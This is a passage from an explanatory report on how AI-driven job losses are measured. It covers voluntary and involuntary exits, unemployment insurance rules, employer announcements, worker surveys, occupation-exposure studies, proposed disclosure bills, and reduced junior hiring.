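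Workers can be dismissed against their will for not using AI even when they had an acceptable alternative. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had told the company's engineers to start using AI coding tools within days. He then held a Saturday meeting with those who had not, and fired the ones without a good reason. These engineers did not want to lose their jobs, but they could have kept them by trying a piece of software, which would have been an acceptable alternative for most people. On that reading, they had more choice than the call-centre agent, who resigned.

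American surveys would record the exits roughly as follows, if each person then looked for work.

| Exit | Survey of employers | Monthly household survey | Displaced worker questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a buyout | Quit | Job leaver | Depends on the reason given |
| Resigns rather than train the voice system | Quit | Job leaver | Probably not displaced |
| Leaves after the employer withdraws a layoff | Quit | Job leaver | Probably not displaced |
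| Fired for not using AI tools | Layoff or discharge | Job loser | Not displaced |

Some employers may also try to make people leave without offering them anything. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2026 on a Resume Templates survey in which 53 percent of companies appeared to be avoiding layoffs through "quiet firing". They cut benefits, raised workloads or required more days in the office. Resume Templates sells help with job applications, so it is not the best source for this figure, which also does not show how many people quit or how often AI was the reason. But every worker who left because of these tactics would have counted as a quit.

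### Good cause

State unemployment insurance offices have to decide what counts as "voluntary" when they rule on claims. They normally refuse benefits to people who quit without good cause. In *AI job disruption is here* (Munis, 2026), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a former Labor Department official, says many people wrongly think quitting always disqualifies them. Harassment and breaches of workplace law can count as good cause, and the rules differ from state to state.

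Pennsylvania and New York also differ on buyouts. Pennsylvania's statute protects workers who accept a layoff from a position that is still available, if they do so under a union contract or an established employer plan. In 2012 the state's supreme court held that this can cover early retirement packages that an employer offers to reduce its workforce. New York courts have repeatedly held that leaving to accept an early retirement or severance package is not good cause when continuing work is available. The call-centre agent would have a reasonable claim in Pennsylvania. In New York he would probably need to show that his job was about to be cut, which is hard when the company has not yet decided whom to lay off.

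The difference could change his decision. Suppose he would draw $6,000 in benefits before finding another job, with no reduction for severance pay. If he can claim after a layoff but not after a buyout, signing is worth $9,600. Refusing is now worth $10,600 on average, because a layoff would bring him $9,200 in severance and benefits, so he should refuse. If he can claim either way, signing is worth $15,600 and he should sign. The legal definition of a voluntary exit therefore affects how many workers accept buyouts.

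New York's rule is closer to Olsaretti's view because it depends on whether the worker had an alternative, although a job that may vanish in three months is a poor alternative. Pennsylvania's rule depends more on who wanted the workforce to shrink. For mass cuts due to AI, Pennsylvania's approach has a practical advantage, because it is much easier for an official to find out whether the employer had a plan to reduce staff than to find out what each worker feared.

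Many people never get an official decision because they don't claim benefits. Earlier studies cited in *Barriers to Benefits* (McQuillan and Moore, 2026) found that about half of unemployed Americans who qualify for benefits claim them. Using Washington State records, *Firms and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up* (Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, 2021) likewise found that nearly half of the workers who appeared eligible did not claim.

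In 2022, only 26 percent of unemployed people who had worked in the previous 12 months had applied for unemployment insurance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023). This is lower than the estimate of one half but does not contradict it, because the group includes people who were not entitled to benefits. Of those who had not applied, 55 percent believed that they were ineligible, which is about four in ten of the whole group. Some were surely right, but a worker who signed a resignation in return for a payment might wrongly assume that he is ineligible.

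Employers also influence whether workers claim unemployment insurance. In most states, their taxes rise when former workers claim, and Hertel-Fernandez told Munis that a quarter of applicants say their employer tried to contest the claim. In Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury (2025), *Employers and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up*, firms that appeal claims more often also have fewer workers who claim. This is consistent with appeals discouraging claims, but does not prove that they do. Low-wage workers were less likely to claim than middle-wage workers, and their employers were more likely to appeal when they did.

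The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for easier access to benefits, gives a more direct example in *Increasing Application Rates to Increase UI Recipiency*. It warns that some employers may tell workers they are not eligible for benefits, or ask them to sign legally unenforceable documents, but it does not say how common this is. An agent who gets such a document with his buyout may believe it and never apply, even in a state that would have paid him.

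## How anyone knows that AI was the cause

Whether someone chose to lose a job is a separate question from whether AI caused the loss. The claims processor would have lost her job against her will even if her insurer had cut it because customers were leaving. AI was clearly the reason the translator's clients offered less, but she may have stopped work voluntarily if she could have lived on $125 a day. So even a survey that sorted quits from layoffs perfectly would not show how many job losses were due to AI.

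AI caused the processor's layoff if the insurer would not have laid her off without the software. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so researchers ask employers, ask workers, or compare occupations in which people use AI a lot with those in which they hardly use it. Their results differ widely.

### What employers announce

Newspapers usually take their figures on AI job losses from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that U.S. employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023.

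The 2025 figures below come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). The 2026 total comes from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The 2026 AI figure is also Challenger's count, as reported in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

| | 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts | 1,206,374 | 692,510 |
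| Cuts that employers attributed to AI | 54,836 | 142,393 |
| AI share of announced cuts | 4.5% | 20.6% |
| All layoffs and discharges | 21.2 million | about 20 million |
| AI-attributed cuts compared with all layoffs and discharges | 0.26% | about 0.7% |

The 20 million is an estimate based on the average month in 2025 and on the 1.9 million layoffs and discharges that employers reported for March 2026. So employers announced one AI-attributed cut for roughly every 390 layoffs in 2025 and one for every 140 in 2026. AI's share of announced cuts rose much faster than this ratio, partly because the federal government's mass cuts of early 2025, which made up 293,753 of that year's announced cuts, did not recur.

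The totals depend on how Challenger classifies the cuts. Its 2025 list has a separate heading, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", with 20,219 cuts. Adding these to the cuts under the AI heading gives 75,055, over a third more. The cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the total, so the firm files each cut under only one reason, even if the employer had several.

Challenger counted 20,992 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October. Much of that increase probably came from Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio. It said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790. If Challenger filed all of Procter & Gamble's cuts under AI, the November figure includes some jobs that will still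 exist in 2029 and some that would have been cut even without AI.

Counts of announced AI layoffs include too much, because employers do not always carry out the cuts they announce and some of the cuts are offers of early retirement. The counts also miss layoffs, because most employers announce nothing. A dentist who replaces a receptionist with a booking system, for example, makes no public announcement. The cuts that Challenger counted in 2025, for all reasons, equaled about 6 percent of that year's layoffs and discharges.

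### Why employers may exaggerate or hide AI's part

*The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives reasons why employers might overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A company looks innovative if it cuts jobs because of AI, but badly run if it cuts them because sales are slow or because it hired too many people a few years earlier. Critics call the resulting exaggeration "AI-washing". Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman from Nevada, went further in his office's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), saying that too many companies are using AI "as cover to push workers out".

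But an employer may also keep quiet about AI. Its remaining staff may resist software that has just replaced their colleagues, and public anger could strengthen proposals to tax the use of AI.

Official filings give some idea of what employers say when they are not addressing investors. Federal law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs and closures. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file these notices whether automation, including AI, contributed to the layoffs. According to press reports, no employer had said yes in the first few months. Employers may have hidden AI's part, since admitting it gains them nothing with investors, but AI may also have caused few of those layoffs. Beech explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) that the notices also leave out remote workers,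 independent contractors and the staff of smaller employers, and that they go to state and local governments but not to the federal government.

Even an honest employer may not know that AI was the cause. The Congressional Research Service describes a precedent in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers why they had made mass layoffs. From 2004 to 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work out of the country. Later studies linked rising imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period.

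Employers may have been truthful about the other 65,000. The survey covered only mass layoffs, and a furniture maker that lost its customers to a Chinese competitor had not moved any work abroad, so it would truthfully have reported weak sales. The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a contractor in Omaha answers calls for a hotel chain, and the chain replaces it with a voice system. The contractor lays off 80 people and truthfully says that it lost a contract. Challenger has a category for lost contracts, with 16,797 cuts in 2025, and nothing in the count would connect the 80 layoffs with AI.

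### What laid-off workers say

The polling company Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words. In the first quarter of 2026, only 1 percent named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Of the people asked, 80 percent had lost their jobs within the past year.

If 1 percent of all layoffs and discharges were due to AI, that would be about 210,000 a year, which is not far from what employers announced for 2026. The agreement may be partly luck, because any share from 0.6 to 1.4 percent would round to 1, and that range implies about 130,000 to 300,000 layoffs. Gallup also asked only people who were still out of work, so it missed anyone who had quickly found another job. Still, the result makes it very unlikely that AI's share of announced cuts, about 21 percent in 2026,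 applies to all layoffs. At that rate, AI would have caused some 4 million layoffs in eleven months.

Gallup's figure is probably too low, because workers know only what their employer tells them. Many of the people Gallup surveyed mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and James and Pendell point out that AI could have caused any of these. In the Illinois survey of laid-off workers, nearly 40 percent did not know why their employer had not suggested a pay cut, so some probably did not know whether software had influenced the decision either. Other workers may wrongly blame AI because it is in the news, or because it is easier to accept than a manager's low opinion of their work.

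Even a well-informed worker like the programmer can find it hard to say whether AI caused her layoff. Her employer divided her work among colleagues who use coding agents, but no machine took over her whole job, so she could reasonably give the cause as "AI", "cost-cutting" or "they kept the others". A Gallup finding may reflect cases like hers. Among laid-off people, 62 percent used AI once a year or less, compared with 50 percent of people with jobs, and the difference remained after Gallup allowed for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Tech workers who had used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who had used it more.

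Employers may be choosing to keep the people who use AI, in which case AI affects who loses a job even if it does not reduce the number of jobs. But people who rarely use AI may also do different work from those who use it daily, or be less adaptable in other ways that Gallup did not measure.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

Statistical studies do not rely on anyone's explanation of why a job was lost. Researchers begin by estimating each occupation's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that AI can do or that people use it for. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) counts a task fully if people hand it over to AI, half if they do it with AI, and not at all if AI cannot do it. Suppose a translator spends half her time on routine texts that AI can translate alone, 30 percent on difficult texts that she translates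 with its help, and 20 percent on phone calls with clients. Her exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.65.

Researchers compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after AI tools became common. If employment rises by 2 percent in the less exposed occupations and falls by 1 percent in the more exposed ones, the gap is 3 percentage points. It measures AI's effect only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

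Most of these studies have found no clear gap. Meng and Chen asked how large a job loss the studies could have missed. They used a survey in which American workers report how much of their working time they spend using generative AI and how much time it saves them. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, AI use took up 4.1 to 6.3 percent of all working hours and saved 1.4 to 2.2 percent, or a little over 20 minutes for each hour of use.

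They then took an extreme case, which they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the time saved into lower employment. An office of 50 people where AI saves each person 2 percent of their time would then employ 49. Employers don't have to do this, since people could do more work or go home earlier, but it is a natural benchmark for a large effect.

The main calculation repeats a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, for early 2022 to early 2026. Employment grew about 1.3 percent more in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, but the margin of error runs from about 5 percent less growth to 7.6 percent more. Full conversion would have left the exposed occupations roughly 4.6 percent behind, which is just inside that range.

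Meng and Chen also express this result as the fall in employment for each unit of working time spent with AI. If employers had converted every hour saved into lost jobs, the fall would be 0.36, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.39. In a similar comparison that follows a study by Bharat Chandar, full conversion would be 0.35, and the data are consistent with up to 0.45. The absence of a clear gap between more and less exposed occupations therefore does not rule out full conversion, though it is not evidence for it either, since the best single estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster.

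The calculation is close enough that small technical choices can change the result. One variant of the Budget Lab comparison, which allows for trends before 2020, at first appeared to exclude full conversion. It no longer did when Meng and Chen increased the number of simulated samples used to calculate the margin of error from 499 to almost two million.

If employers had converted all the reported time savings into job cuts, the country would have lost about 2.3 million jobs at a saving of 1.4 percent of working hours, or 3.5 million at 2.2 percent. Employers attributed only 214,218 cuts to AI from 2023 to November 2026. Nobody can yet say where between these figures the true number lies.

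Another of Meng and Chen's calculations shows how a comparison of this kind can overstate the effect of AI. Across 686 occupations, employment from 2022 to 2025 grew about 2.7 percent less for every standard deviation of additional exposure to AI. The same comparison for 2016 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, gives a gap of 1.6 percent in the same direction, though that gap could be due to chance. Exposed occupations may already have been growing more slowly for other reasons. When Meng and Chen compared occupations only within the same broad field, the recent gap shrank to 0.7 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

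The employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations can overstate or understate job losses, even when the two groups had similar trends before AI. If a translator gives up and becomes a teaching assistant, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap exaggerates the number of jobs lost. If she cannot find work and stops eating out, a waiter may lose his job too, and the gap will be too small because employment fell in both groups. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they made several of their choices after seeing the results.

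The table puts the evidence from all three methods on roughly the same scale.

| Evidence | Latest result | Rough size | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' announcements | 142,393 cuts attributed to AI, January to November 2026 | 155,000 a year | Too high where AI is an excuse or the cut does not happen, too low because most employers announce nothing |
| Laid-off workers' answers | 1% named AI or automation, early 2026 | 210,000 layoffs a year | Probably too low, because employers seldom explain their decisions |
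| Comparisons of occupations | No clear gap, 2022 to early 2026 | From no loss to about 3.5 million jobs in total | Either direction |

The comparisons measure jobs, not layoffs, so any effect they find includes posts that employers left empty, and these may account for much of it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center told a Senate hearing that the evidence on young workers in exposed fields fits slower hiring better than layoffs.

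A very precise comparison might show that insurers employ 10 percent fewer processors because of AI, but it would still not show whether this particular processor would otherwise have kept her job.

### A bill that would make employers report

Two senators, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed in November 2025 to collect the information from employers by law. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), or S. 3108, companies listed on the stock market and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would decide which other private companies had to report, and would publish the results. Each employer would give four numbers for its American operations:

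- people it laid off, where the layoffs were "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work
- people it hired, where the hiring was substantially due to its adoption of AI
- positions that somebody held in the previous quarter and that it decided not to refill, for a reason substantially due to AI
- people it was retraining, for a reason substantially due to AI

The third count would be new and useful because it could include jobs that end without a layoff. If the call-centre agent takes the payment and the company gives his work to the voice system, his position belongs in this count even though he resigned. The graduate would usually not appear, because the bill covers only positions that someone held in the previous quarter, and firms hire their trainees once a year. The translator would not appear either, because her clients never employed her.

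The bill does not define "substantially due", which could mean "to a considerable extent" or "for the most part". The difference matters when a job cut has more than one cause. Suppose an insurer has 100 processors, who each settle 20 claims a day. It loses a fifth of its business and also installs software that settles half of all claims without a processor. The table shows how many processors it needs in each case.

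| | Business steady | Business down by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 100 | 80 |
| Software settles half the claims | 50 | 40 |

An insurer lays off 60 people. It would have laid off 20 without its AI software, so 40 of the layoffs would not have happened without AI. If the software had been its only reason to cut staff, it would have laid off 50, so 50 is also a defensible count of the layoffs AI caused. A manager who reads "substantially due" as "due to a considerable extent" could report all 60, since AI played a large part in the overall decision.

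The number of layoffs attributed to AI could also be zero, depending on the order of events. If the insurer had installed the software a year earlier and kept everyone on until business fell, it would have laid off nobody had the downturn not happened. It could then report, without lying, that the layoffs were due mostly to lost business. All four answers are about the same 60 people, and no rule could identify which 40 of them lost their jobs to AI, because they all did the same work.

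Other bills set the threshold differently. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which the Indiana Republican Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would make employers disclose whether AI was "a factor" in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call. That question is easier to answer, and the insurer would have to say yes whichever came first. But an employer would also have to say yes whether AI caused two of 60 layoffs or 58 of them. It might be better to ask employers how many people they would have laid off without AI. Their answers would still be estimates, but they would all be estimating the same thing.

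S. 3108 also contains no penalty for wrong answers and no procedure for checking answers. An employer that exaggerates AI's role to please investors could repeat the exaggeration on the form, although it might be more careful in an official report than in an interview.

Horsford introduced the House version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), or H.R. 9352, in June 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican who represents Guam. It has the same purpose as the Senate bill and would also apply to major companies and federal agencies.

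In June 2026, neither the Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* nor the House bill, *To require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts, and for other purposes*, had moved beyond referral to committee, according to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

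### What the government plans to collect

Existing federal surveys could not fill the gap without changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by industry every month but does not record why they disappear, and its figures for each occupation combine three years of answers, so they are slow to reflect new trends. The Census Bureau comes closest to asking whether AI is the cause. Every two weeks it surveys businesses, and since 2025 it has asked them whether their use of AI is raising or lowering their total employment. The Congressional Research Service warns that the survey has a low response rate compared with other federal surveys. Beech adds that the Census Bureau does not link the answers to its own records of who worked where, so nobody can check whether firms that say AI is shrinking their workforce are letting people go.

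Congress attached a statement to the 2026 budget that "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effect on the economy, including job losses. In a March letter, nine members of the U.S. Senate (2026), including Hawley and Warner, asked the bureau, the Labor Department and the Census Bureau to include AI questions in the monthly household survey. They also asked that the survey of employers record how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to a firm's use of AI.

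The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), argued against putting such questions in the survey of employers. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, it collects totals without data on individual workers, and a longer form might discourage more businesses from responding. The foundation would prefer that states add occupation and hours to the wage records that nearly all employers already file every quarter for unemployment insurance. With those records, researchers could see within months that insurers employed fewer processors, and could track what the processors earned afterwards.

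This would make the comparisons between occupations much more precise, but it would not reveal the reason for any particular layoff. The questions the foundation proposes for the household survey would not reveal it either. Interviewers would ask people with jobs whether AI has changed the size of their team, but would not ask unemployed people whether AI had anything to do with losing their jobs. The obvious place to ask would be among the displaced worker questions, where interviewers already record whether an employer abolished a position.

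The Labor Department has so far agreed to less than the senators asked for. According to Beech, it plans to work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis on an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would publish regular analyses of AI adoption, jobs displaced by AI and wages. In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, admitted that "the government does not have the data". He said the department had signed data-sharing agreements with technology companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and would publish the findings.

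These companies can help track how businesses use AI from month to month, which is the part of the problem that surveys handle worst. OpenAI may be able to tell that an insurer's staff send its models thousands of claims a day, but it does not know whether the insurer then laid anyone off, or would have done so without AI. All four companies also build or sell AI, so they have an interest in how many job losses the public attributes to it.

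## Jobs that vanish without a layoff

An employer that needs fewer people can wait for workers to leave and not replace them, instead of dismissing anyone. Managers call this attrition. Everyone who leaves has chosen to, but the firm ends up with fewer jobs.

### Shrinking by attrition

Suppose a firm employs 100 people, 15 percent of them quit every year, and it replaces none of them because new AI software does their work. It has 85 employees after one year and 72 after two. Over those two years it reports 28 quits and no layoffs to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. None of the 28 counts as displaced if they left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a move. S. 3108, a Senate bill, would make employers count the jobs they left unfilled because of AI, but Congress has not passed it.

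A quit rate of 15 percent is not unusual. American employers reported 3.2 million quits in November 2025, about 2 percent of all jobs. At that monthly rate, the firm would shrink to about 62 people in two years.

Attrition is too slow for very deep cuts. If software could do half the firm's work, attrition of 15 percent a year would take more than four years to halve the staff. Attrition also slows when many employers freeze hiring at once, because people quit less when fewer firms are hiring. If widespread freezes cut the firm's quit rate to 8 percent, it would still have 85 people after two years and would have to lay off about 13 to get down to 72.

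Employers have more reason to rely on attrition where dismissing people is difficult. Sweden's last-in-first-out principle, for example, limits whom an employer can dismiss. According to an article in ProMarket, Swedish employers with high AI exposure are not replacing people who leave and are hiring less than before, but do not appear to be laying off junior workers in large numbers.

### Who loses when nobody is dismissed

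Most of the 28 people who left the firm lost nothing, since they would have gone anyway. A few may have quit because they saw that the firm wasn't replacing colleagues who left and expected worse to come, so their resignations are less clearly voluntary. The 72 who stayed may have more work, but they still have their jobs.

If the firm had kept its staff at 100, it would have hired 15 people each year, or 30 in total. This is two more than the number of posts it lost, because about two of the first year's recruits would also have quit and needed replacing. Some of the 30 offers it never made would have gone to people who already had jobs, whose old posts would then have opened up for others. Someone left without work by the freeze may therefore never have heard of the firm.

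It is usually impossible to say who would have been hired if a job had not vanished. Suppose a hundred graduates each send out 40 applications, and each application has a 2 percent chance of success. About 55 of them will get at least one offer. If employers cut the number of entry-level jobs by a quarter, the chance per application falls to 1.5 percent, and only about 45 will get an offer. An economist could estimate that the cut left ten more graduates without a job, but could not identify them, because everyone without an offer has the same 40 rejections.

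### Young workers on American payrolls

In November 2026, Irwin and Brown reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects on the labour market may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment in each by age.

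Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

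Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether young workers were leaving exposed jobs faster or entering them more slowly. Separation rates for young workers have fallen since 2022, at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Hiring rates, however, diverged between the two groups. Employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs but do not seem to be pushing them out any faster. There may be exceptions, since the three economists cite a California study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

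Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the totals. This is one reason comparisons of exposed and less exposed occupations can show no clear gap when they include workers of all ages.

The shortfall also does not mean that 19 percent of these young people are unemployed. The two most exposed groups of occupations provided about 57 percent of this age group's jobs in 2022, so an 11 percent fall in those jobs would by itself have reduced the age group's employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations made up for most of that, so the age group's total employment fell by only 1.9 percent. Some people who would have become junior programmers are probably now doing something else.

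### Firms that adopted AI

Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare firms that use it with firms that do not. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) does this with LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025, but they accounted for 16 percent of the jobs in the data.

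Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with that at other firms from 2015 until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than the comparison with other firms would predict. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. The fall in junior jobs at the adopters was concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure.

The fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. From early 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison predicts, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. The net difference of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters. An average adopter has 546 employees, roughly 225 of them junior, so 17 is about 8 percent of its juniors, close to the measured fall.

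Hosseini and Lichtinger's figure of about 80 percent overstates the drop in junior hiring at adopters, which is nearer a quarter. They divide the 4.0 missing hires by 5.06, the average number of junior hires per quarter across all the firms in the sample, but adopters are about five times as large as other firms. An average adopter hires about 30 people a quarter, and about half of them are juniors.

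Junior jobs began to disappear within months of ChatGPT's release, which is surprising because few firms can have reorganised their work around it so quickly. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers were acting on what they expected AI to do. Suppose a trainee would earn her employer $10,000 a year more than her pay, but recruiting and training her would cost $15,000 and eventually laying her off would cost $10,000. If the employer expects to need her for five years, it would gain $25,000 by hiring her. If it expects software to take over her work after two years, it would lose $5,000, so it doesn't hire her.

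In that case AI is the reason the job does not exist, even though AI has done none of the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that the junior jobs may come back if employers have overestimated the software. They cannot test this explanation directly with their data.

### Denmark

Danish evidence points the other way. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, customer support specialists and journalists. The economists linked the answers to official records of each person's job, hours and pay up to December 2024.

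Early-career employment had also fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. The share of early-career workers changed by the same amount at both kinds of workplace, give or take a third of a percentage point, and hiring and separations did not differ. People who had worked there before chatbots arrived did not lose hours either.

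Humlum and Vestergaard calculated the largest part of the decline in the early-career share of Danish employment that chatbot adoption could explain. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. If the early-career share had fallen at all of them by 0.33 percentage points, the largest fall within the margin of error, the overall share would have dropped by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. It actually dropped by about 0.6 points, from around 8 percent, so adoption explains less than a quarter of the decline.

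The American and Danish studies may disagree because they measure adoption differently. Fewer than 4 percent of the American firms count as adopters, compared with 43 percent of the Danish workplaces. A company that recruits a specialist to build AI into its work has probably gone much further than one whose managers tell people to try a chatbot. The difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because the Danish workplaces that also bought their own chatbots and trained staff to use them showed no effect on junior jobs either. Layoffs are also not unusually difficult in Denmark, where hiring and firing costs are about as low as in the United States.

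Employers might also have stopped hiring juniors whether or not they had adopted AI, because they all read the same predictions. Adopters and non-adopters would then look the same, and comparing them would not detect the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the Danish decline, along with changes in the wider economy.

### Why unemployment has not risen

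Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that the unemployment gap between workers with high and low AI exposure had not changed noticeably since ChatGPT came out. It was looking for the rise in unemployment among young people that one might expect if employers were hiring fewer of them. The company used the monthly household survey to compare workers in the quarter of jobs with the highest AI exposure against the 30 percent of workers whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage data. A change of about one percentage point in the gap would have been visible.

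Workers aged 22 to 25, however, started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. The rate did not fall in this way for older workers. Anthropic sells AI and may prefer reassuring results, but this part of its study agrees with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in different data. In July, Fortune (2026) reported an update by Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory, who again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate.

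The household survey can miss this kind of job loss because it classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. A graduate who has never had a job therefore belongs to no occupation, whether exposed to AI or not. If he stops looking for work, the survey no longer counts him as unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids both problems by following recent graduates as a group and including those who said they wanted a job but were not looking.

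Recent graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher under this wider definition, but neither version of the rate rose significantly in the summer of 2026. It is therefore unlikely that large numbers of graduates shut out of jobs by AI are at home and missing from the unemployment figures. They may instead have taken jobs they wanted less, stayed in the jobs they already had, or gone back to university.

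### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Three other changes at about the time AI arrived could have reduced the hiring of young office workers, who often have jobs with high AI exposure. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023. Technology companies cut back after hiring very quickly following the pandemic. Many office jobs became partly remote, which may make juniors harder to train and their work easier to move abroad.

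Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows the gap in employment growth since November 2022 between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
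| None | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. They peaked long before June 2026, but the gap kept widening. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that when interest rates changed unexpectedly before 2022, the firms that later adopted AI did not cut junior jobs more than other firms did.

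Over-hiring does not explain the gap well either. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. If firms that adopted AI had been correcting a hiring spree, their junior employment should first have risen faster than other firms', but Hosseini and Lichtinger found no such rise.

Fairlie and Wu found no overall rise in unemployment among graduates in 2026, but they also found some evidence that it was related to how easily people in an occupation can work remotely.

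Education matters most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halves and its margin of error includes zero. This may reflect a wider problem for young graduates, such as too many degrees for the jobs available. But AI is mostly good at the work graduates do, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The gap also appears among jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence against a problem that affects only graduates.

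Timing also makes it difficult to attribute weaker hiring to AI. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had roughly returned to their earlier positions. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites other researchers' findings that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs weakened in the United States and Britain starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so a decline that began earlier in the year must initially have had another cause.

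Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The American evidence that young people are missing out through fewer hires rather than more dismissals is much stronger than the evidence on why this is happening.

### AI systems as job applicants

A simulation published in October 2026 shows how AI could leave more people out of work without any dismissals. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) models a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. The model treats "hiring" an AI system and buying software as the same thing, because either way the firm fills a position at a certain cost per period.

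People need time to find vacancies, so in each period they make only 0.6 × √(U × V) applications, where U is the number of unemployed people and V the number of open positions. With 100 people looking and 25 openings, this gives 0.6 × √2,500, or 30 applications, so 70 people don't apply for anything. AI systems don't have this delay. Each one without a position applies to five firms every period, and their supply is practically unlimited. Each firm screens its applicants and hires the cheapest one who can do the job. If a person and an AI system cost the same, it hires the person.

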